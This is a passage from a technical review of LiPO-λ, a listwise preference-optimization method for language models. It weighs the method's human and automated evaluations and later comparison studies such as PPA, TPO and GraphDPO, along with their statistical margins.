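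Another possible weakness is that the judge, PaLM 2, may favor longer responses. Its instructions include three worked examples of dialogue, and the longer response wins in all three. In one, several sentences about tipping taxi drivers in the United States beat the single sentence "A standard 10% tip is recommended." The examples for summaries are more balanced and sometimes treat brevity as a strength. The paper's results tables do not include response lengths, so longer answers could account for part of LiPO-λ's lead on dialogue.

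### Human raters

Liu and colleagues also hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rater saw a prompt with one response from each of three models, in random order and without the models' names. The rater scored each response from 1 to 5, then picked the best or chose "no preference". Three raters judged each set, and the majority decided the winner.

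| Method | TL;DR, T5-large | Dialogue, T5-large | TL;DR, T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiPO-λ | 40% (3.80) | 27% (3.72) | 27% (3.90) |
| All-pairs DPO | 19% (3.63) | 20% (3.66) | 25% (3.86) |
| Listwise DPO | 16% (3.67) | 20% (3.66) | 19% (3.81) |

The percentages show how often each method won, and the numbers in brackets are average quality scores. In each evaluation, the remaining quarter to a third of cases had no winner.

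The first result, in which people chose LiPO-λ's summaries about twice as often as those from all-pairs DPO, is the paper's strongest evidence for LiPO-λ. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its human evaluations, but it reports that 50 raters took part in this one and completed a median of 24.5 tasks each. If the mean was similar, they made about 1,200 judgments, enough for roughly 400 sets of summaries. The margin of error for the difference between two methods would then be about 7 points, far less than the observed lead of 21 points.

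The lead on dialogue is 7 points, which would be borderline in an evaluation of the same size. A sample task in the paper's appendix suggests why raters often had no preference. Someone asks whether companies hide things in long user agreements, and all three models begin with "Yes, this is a common practice" and continue in nearly the same words. The answers are all repetitive.

With T5-XXL, LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO on summaries shrinks to 2 points, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues ran this evaluation to verify the gains on the larger model, but in discussing the result they mention only that raters preferred LiPO-λ to listwise DPO. "A clear margin" therefore fits the human results for summaries from the small model, but not from the large one. The evaluations don't show why the lead shrank. Larger models may gain less from the weighting, or the small-model result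 may have been unusually favourable.

The human and PaLM 2 evaluations also differ on where LiPO-λ helps most. With T5-large, its lead is larger on dialogue in AutoSxS but larger on summaries in the human evaluation. The test design may explain some of this. AutoSxS compares each model with the reference answer, so if two models both beat the reference, each gets one win even when one response is much better than the other. Human raters compared the models directly and could notice that difference.

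### Training on human rankings

The experiments so far used training labels from a reward model. Liu and colleagues also ran one test with labels taken directly from people, using the OpenAssistant conversations. They kept English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left about 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for validation. The policy was T5-large, and the top-ranked reply was the reference answer.

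LiPO-λ won 27.10% of the AutoSxS comparisons, compared with 25.48% for all-pairs DPO and 23.54% for listwise DPO. With 155 prompts, its lead over all-pairs DPO was about 2.5 prompts, since a tie can count as half a win.

The 1.6-point lead in the OpenAssistant test is far too small to show that one method is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar example with 164 questions and models that answer about half of them correctly. In an unpaired test, one model would need a lead of about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. At the lower win rates in the OpenAssistant test, the same calculation gives about 10 points. A paired test would require a smaller lead, but the LiPO paper reports neither a paired result nor any interval for this experiment.

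The abstract also claims a clear margin on "real rankwise preference data", but this experiment, which is the basis for that claim, doesn't justify it. The experiment also doesn't test one of the method's supposed advantages, because labels made from rankings are always evenly spaced.

### List size and the parts of the weight

To examine where the improvement comes from, Liu and colleagues also varied the list size on TL;DR. Most methods, including all-pairs DPO, improved when they learned from more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists grew. This supports the idea that LiPO-λ's weighting makes better use of long lists, at least on this task.

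Moving from two responses per prompt to eight also quadruples the amount of generated text and increases the number of distinct pairs the reward model can compare from 1 to 28. The experiment does not show whether eight responses to one prompt work better than two responses to each of four prompts.

The second experiment compared the full lambda weight with three simpler versions. One gave every pair the same weight, which is all-pairs DPO. Another fixed the gap in gain at 1, so that only the positions in the current ranking mattered, and a third fixed the gap in discount at 1, so that only the labels mattered. The full weight did best on both TL;DR and dialogue, which suggests that both parts contribute. Liu and colleagues present these results in a bar chart without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much each part adds. The label part is especially interesting because a method that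 used it alone would not need to rank the responses during training. The experiment did not include the newer LambdaLoss weight.

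## Have later tests and methods borne LiPO out?

Later experiments support training on longer lists much more clearly than they support the lambda weight. When researchers outside Google compared LiPO-λ with all-pairs DPO, the winner changed with the model and the benchmark, and most of the differences were small. LiPO-λ did better against DPO trained on one pair per prompt, but that comparison mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the extra responses.

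### A comparison on newer models

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) test LiPO most directly in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, a preprint they later revised for EMNLP, a language processing conference, as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025). They compare their own method, called OPO in the preprint and PPA in the final version, with several baselines, including LiPO-λ, which they call LambdaRank. The final version repeats the preprint's results for two models and adds results for a third.

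The training data cover about 60,000 prompts. Each prompt started with nine responses, four from various models in the UltraFeedback dataset and five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored every response between 0 and 1. Zhao, Wang and Yin then kept the two best, the two worst and four of the five in between. Unlike in Google's pipeline, the responses came from other models, and ArmoRM rated each one individually.

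The table shows how often, in percent, each trained model beat the fine-tuned model it started from. A pairwise reward model and ArmoRM judged responses to 1,968 test prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and the 80 questions of MT-Bench, two tests of general conversation.

| Model | Method | Pairwise reward model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
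| Qwen2-0.5B | Single-pair DPO | 60.75 | 56.86 | 57.95 | 52.81 | 57.09 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | All-pairs DPO | 63.82 | 60.54 | 57.23 | 53.13 | 58.68 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | LiPO-λ | 62.30 | 59.04 | 58.72 | 55.31 | 58.84 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | PPA | 64.25 | 61.36 | 61.64 | 53.44 | 60.17 |
| Mistral-7B | Single-pair DPO | 71.90 | 70.66 | 74.75 | 52.19 | 67.38 |
| Mistral-7B | All-pairs DPO | 85.34 | 83.31 | 82.79 | 61.56 | 78.25 |
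| Mistral-7B | LiPO-λ | 85.11 | 82.52 | 86.13 | 69.06 | 80.71 |
| Mistral-7B | PPA | 84.98 | 83.05 | 87.54 | 67.81 | 80.85 |

With Mistral-7B, switching from single-pair to all-pairs DPO raised the average by 10.9 points, and adding the lambda weights raised it by another 2.5. The larger gain seems to come from seeing more responses rather than comparing more pairs. A version of DPO that compares only the best response with each of the other seven averaged 79.23, slightly more than all-pairs DPO, which uses 28 pairs. Training on longer lists also took more time, with all-pairs DPO needing more than twelve hours and single-pair DPO three and a half. Nobody tested whether single-pair DPO would catch up if it were trained on more prompts.

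The 2.5-point average gain from weighting is fragile. LiPO-λ scores slightly below all-pairs DPO on both reward models, and about three-quarters of its lead in the average comes from MT-Bench, where it leads by 7.5 points, or six questions. If each question is scored as a simple win or loss, the margin of error for that difference is about 15 points. On AlpacaEval, its 3.3-point lead is slightly smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points.

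Longer answers may also have helped LiPO-λ on AlpacaEval. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters or tokens (the unit isn't given), compared with 1,054 for all-pairs DPO. Among the methods tested on Mistral-7B, all those averaging above 1,090 won at least 85.8% of their comparisons, while all those below 1,060 won less than 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length, but the comparison can't rule it out.

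LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO also varied with β. With Mistral-7B, it led on AlpacaEval and both reward models at β = 0.1, but only on AlpacaEval at 0.05, the better setting for both methods. Zhao, Wang and Yin list a single random seed and give no confidence intervals, so we can't directly tell whether such changes come from β or from variation between runs.

A baseline in the EMNLP version gives a rough idea of this variation. The paper calls it RankNet but never defines it. As usually defined, with every preference treated as certain, RankNet has the same loss as all-pairs DPO. Yet with Mistral-7B it won 86.94% of AlpacaEval comparisons, over four points more than all-pairs DPO and slightly more than LiPO-λ. It also scored higher than LiPO-λ on both reward models. Either RankNet and all-pairs DPO differ in some undocumented way, or retraining alone can produce a gap larger than the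 one between LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO.

LiPO-λ did less well with the third model, Llama 3.1 8B. It trailed all-pairs DPO by 1.2 and 1.7 points on the reward models and by 2.0 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but led by 0.7 on AlpacaEval.

Later results partly support Google's finding that LiPO-λ keeps improving as lists grow. With Qwen2-0.5B and a β of 0.1, its win rate under the pairwise reward model rose from 60.85% with two responses per list to 61.10%, 62.09% and 62.30% with four, six and eight. But all-pairs DPO reached 63.26% with four responses and stayed ahead. With a β of 0.05, LiPO-λ's win rate peaked at six responses and then fell.

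Zhao, Wang and Yin also had 20 human raters judge 300 pairs of responses, divided among three comparisons. The raters preferred PPA to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ 54% of the time. With about 100 pairs in each comparison, the margin of error is about 10 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods.

### Training on the ranking measure itself

PPA takes a more direct route to DCG than LiPO-λ does, by replacing the ranking with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. Its target is normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by the highest value possible for the list:

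$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPA}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{(\hat{P}G)_j}{\log_2(1+j)}.$$

$N$ is the highest possible DCG and $G$ holds the gains of the responses. $\hat{P}$ is a table that divides each rank among the responses. Before a final rescaling, the share of rank $j$ that goes to response $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{(K+1-2j)\,s_i-\sum_k|s_i-s_k|}{t}\right).$$

The temperature $t$ controls how sharp the division is. In the earlier example, A, B and C had scores of 0.0, 0.4 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, B receives 88% of first place and C nearly all the rest. At a temperature of 1, B receives 44%, C 36% and A 20%. At the higher temperature, a small rise in A's score noticeably changes its share of first place, so the loss has a useful gradient even before A overtakes another response. The rescaling makes each response's shares add up to one across all ranks. Without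 it, Qwen2-0.5B's win rate, measured with the pairwise reward model, fell from 64.25% to 57.32%.

Zhao, Wang and Yin found that performance tended to fall when they lowered the temperature to approximate true NDCG more closely. They suggest two reasons. A close approximation has the same flat stretches as DCG, which provide little gradient to learn from. And when several good responses have similar labels, forcing them into separate ranks can make some of them less likely. Mistral-7B trained with ApproxNDCG, another smooth version of NDCG, averaged 77.50, below all-pairs DPO. These results weaken the case for treating DCG as the goal of alignment, since PPA works best with a looser approximation of it.

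Replacing the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the label itself changed the two reward-model win rates by less than one point, as expected for labels between 0 and 1. Three other discount formulas lowered the results by about one to two points, within the margin of error.

The EMNLP version adds a theoretical argument for why NDCG training should reverse more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO or LiPO-λ. It assumes that NDCG training shifts the log-odds between a better and a worse response by a small, consistent amount, while DPO produces larger and more variable shifts. The conclusion doesn't follow. If the reference policy gives the worse response a log-probability 1 higher than the better one, a shift with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 almost never reverses their order, but a shift with a mean and standard deviation of 1 does so half the time. Both shifts satisfy the proof's assumptions. Zhao,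 Wang and Yin measured more reversals under PPA, so the effect may be real even though the proof fails.

Other researchers have turned NDCG into a training loss. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) introduces Direct Ranking Preference Optimization, which builds a differentiable NDCG from permutation matrices. The method changes how each response is scored, as well as the loss.

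### Lambda weights for mathematical reasoning

In Tree Preference Optimization (TPO), Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) applied the lambda weight to solutions of mathematical problems. They started with 10,795 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct continued the correct solution from various intermediate steps, producing eight more solutions per problem that branch off like a tree. ChatGPT then scored each of the ten solutions from −100 to 100, using the correct one as a guide.

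TPO trains on the whole list with the same weighted logistic loss as LiPO-λ, but it also compares two solutions step by step and multiplies the score difference at each step by one plus the similarity of the two steps' meanings. Across five models, TPO beat ordinary DPO by 1.4 to 4.2 points on average over four mathematical tests (MATH, SVAMP, ASDiv and GSM-Plus). As in the Mistral-7B experiment, much of this gain could come from training on ten solutions per problem instead of two.

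Liao and colleagues also compared ranking losses on two models. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests, with the lambda loss shown both with and without the adjustment for similar steps:

| Loss | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 49.07 | 70.43 |
| List-MLE | 51.62 | 71.87 |
| Pairwise logistic | 53.27 | 72.65 |
| Lambda, no step adjustment | 54.00 | 73.11 |
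| Lambda with step adjustment (TPO) | 54.43 | 73.36 |

The losses rank in the same order as in Google's results, with the lambda loss first and softmax last. Without the step adjustment, the lambda loss leads the pairwise loss by 0.7 and 0.5 points. Liao and colleagues repeated the training 20 times to test the step adjustment. Judging by their standard errors, a single run's average varies by about 0.2 points on Qwen2-7B, so the lead on that model is probably more than training noise.

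But the pairwise loss in this comparison may be a DPO variant that compares only the best solution with each of the others, rather than all-pairs DPO. Its results are identical to that variant's in all four tests on Qwen2-7B, and differ in only one test on DeepSeekMath, by 0.1 points. If the two rows describe the same run, the pairwise loss used nine pairs per problem while the lambda loss could use up to 45, so the lambda loss's lead could come partly from the extra pairs rather than only from its weights.

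Training on mathematics also lowered Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 75.00 to 68.32 with DPO and 65.85 with TPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of what it had learned about programming.

### Ties and partial orders

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Pairs*, a paper from Amazon. They argue that listwise methods, including LiPO, assume strict total orders and therefore learn from arbitrary orderings of tied responses. For example, when a model attempts a problem eight times, a checker may mark three solutions correct and five incorrect, with no reason to rank the three correct ones against each other.

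This criticism is fair for list-MLE but not for LiPO-λ, which leaves out tied pairs. With three correct and five incorrect solutions, LiPO-λ uses only the 15 pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect solution.

Ties can still affect LiPO-λ through its weights. Suppose the three correct solutions are labeled 1, the incorrect ones are labeled 0, and the correct ones currently rank first to third. When paired with an incorrect solution in eighth place, the first-place solution gets a weight of 0.685 and the third-place solution gets 0.185. The two correct solutions are equally good, but the one with the higher current score gets more weight.

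The Amazon team's alternative, GraphDPO, represents preferences as a graph with an arrow from each better response to each worse one. Every response $i$ then competes jointly with all the responses below it:

$$\ell_i = -s_i+\log\sum_{k\in\{i\}\cup W_i}e^{s_k},$$

where $W_i$ is the set of responses worse than $i$. With two responses, this is again the DPO loss. A graph can also describe cases that labels can't, such as a response that is better than one rival but impossible to compare with another. However, all the experiments sort responses into ordered groups of equals, which LiPO's labels can represent just as well.

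Liu, Sun and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematical problems and on APPS, a programming benchmark. Every preference method used eight responses per prompt, although DPO learned only from the best and worst of them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over several random seeds:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
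| Single-pair DPO | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
| PRO | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 | 68.84 ± 0.37 |
| LiPO | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |

These GraphDPO figures are for the version without access to reference solutions, which makes the comparison fairer. The "PRO" baseline is GraphDPO with its graph structure removed, so it is probably closer to listwise DPO than to Song and colleagues' original PRO.

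LiPO beat single-pair DPO by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH-500, but by only 0.6 on APPS, which is less than the variation between seeds. The small lead on APPS is surprising because APPS scores a program by the share of tests it passes, and such graded labels should suit LiPO-λ best. In the math tests, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, so every usable pair has the same gap in gain and only the ranks change the weights. These differences don't isolate the effect of the lambda weights because there is no all-pairs DPO baseline.

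GraphDPO's lead over LiPO ranged from 2.0 to 4.0 points. If the LiPO baseline follows the published formula, skipping ties can't explain this lead, because both methods skip them. The joint competition among responses is a more likely cause, and the Amazon team credits it for much of the improvement on GSM8K. The paper doesn't describe how the team implemented or tuned LiPO.

GraphDPO also trains online, sampling new responses from the current policy. Liu and colleagues at Google had left online training of LiPO to future work. The Amazon team seems likely to have trained its LiPO baseline the same way, though it doesn't say so. If so, the experiment is also an early trial of online LiPO.

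### Errors in the ranking

Ranking labels can also be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies lists whose ranking labels are uncertain. According to Wu and colleagues, existing methods for handling unreliable preferences mainly deal with pairs, and they allow for errors at the level of the dataset, the prompt or the pair.

LiPO-λ treats every label as exact, so the damage from a mistake depends partly on the current ranking. In the earlier example, suppose the reward model had scored B above C when C was really better. While the policy ranks them B, C, A, the mistaken pair carries 37% of the total weight, slightly more than the third it would have in all-pairs DPO. Once the ranking becomes A, B, C, the pair's share falls to 10%. The weights can limit the harm from a mistake lower in the list, but they increase it when the mistake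 involves the response at the top.

### How researchers have used LiPO

Zhao, Wang and Yin explicitly adopt LiPO's general framework and use an NDCG loss as the ranking loss within it. But they and the Amazon team use LiPO-λ, with its lambda loss, only as a baseline.

By contrast, Liao and colleagues build TPO on the same lambda-weighted loss as LiPO-λ, but they take the weight from the 2006 LambdaRank paper and don't cite LiPO. A count of citations to LiPO would therefore miss TPO, the most similar of these methods to LiPO-λ, while including papers that merely mention LiPO.

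The loss doesn't need specialised software. Liao and colleagues implemented TPO on top of TRL, an open-source library for training language models from preferences. The Amazon team built GraphDPO on verl, another open-source library, by replacing the loss in an existing training recipe. Computing the lambda weights adds little to training time. In Zhao, Wang and Yin's experiments with Mistral-7B and eight responses per prompt, training with LiPO-λ took 12 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 12 hours and 38 minutes for all-pairs DPO.
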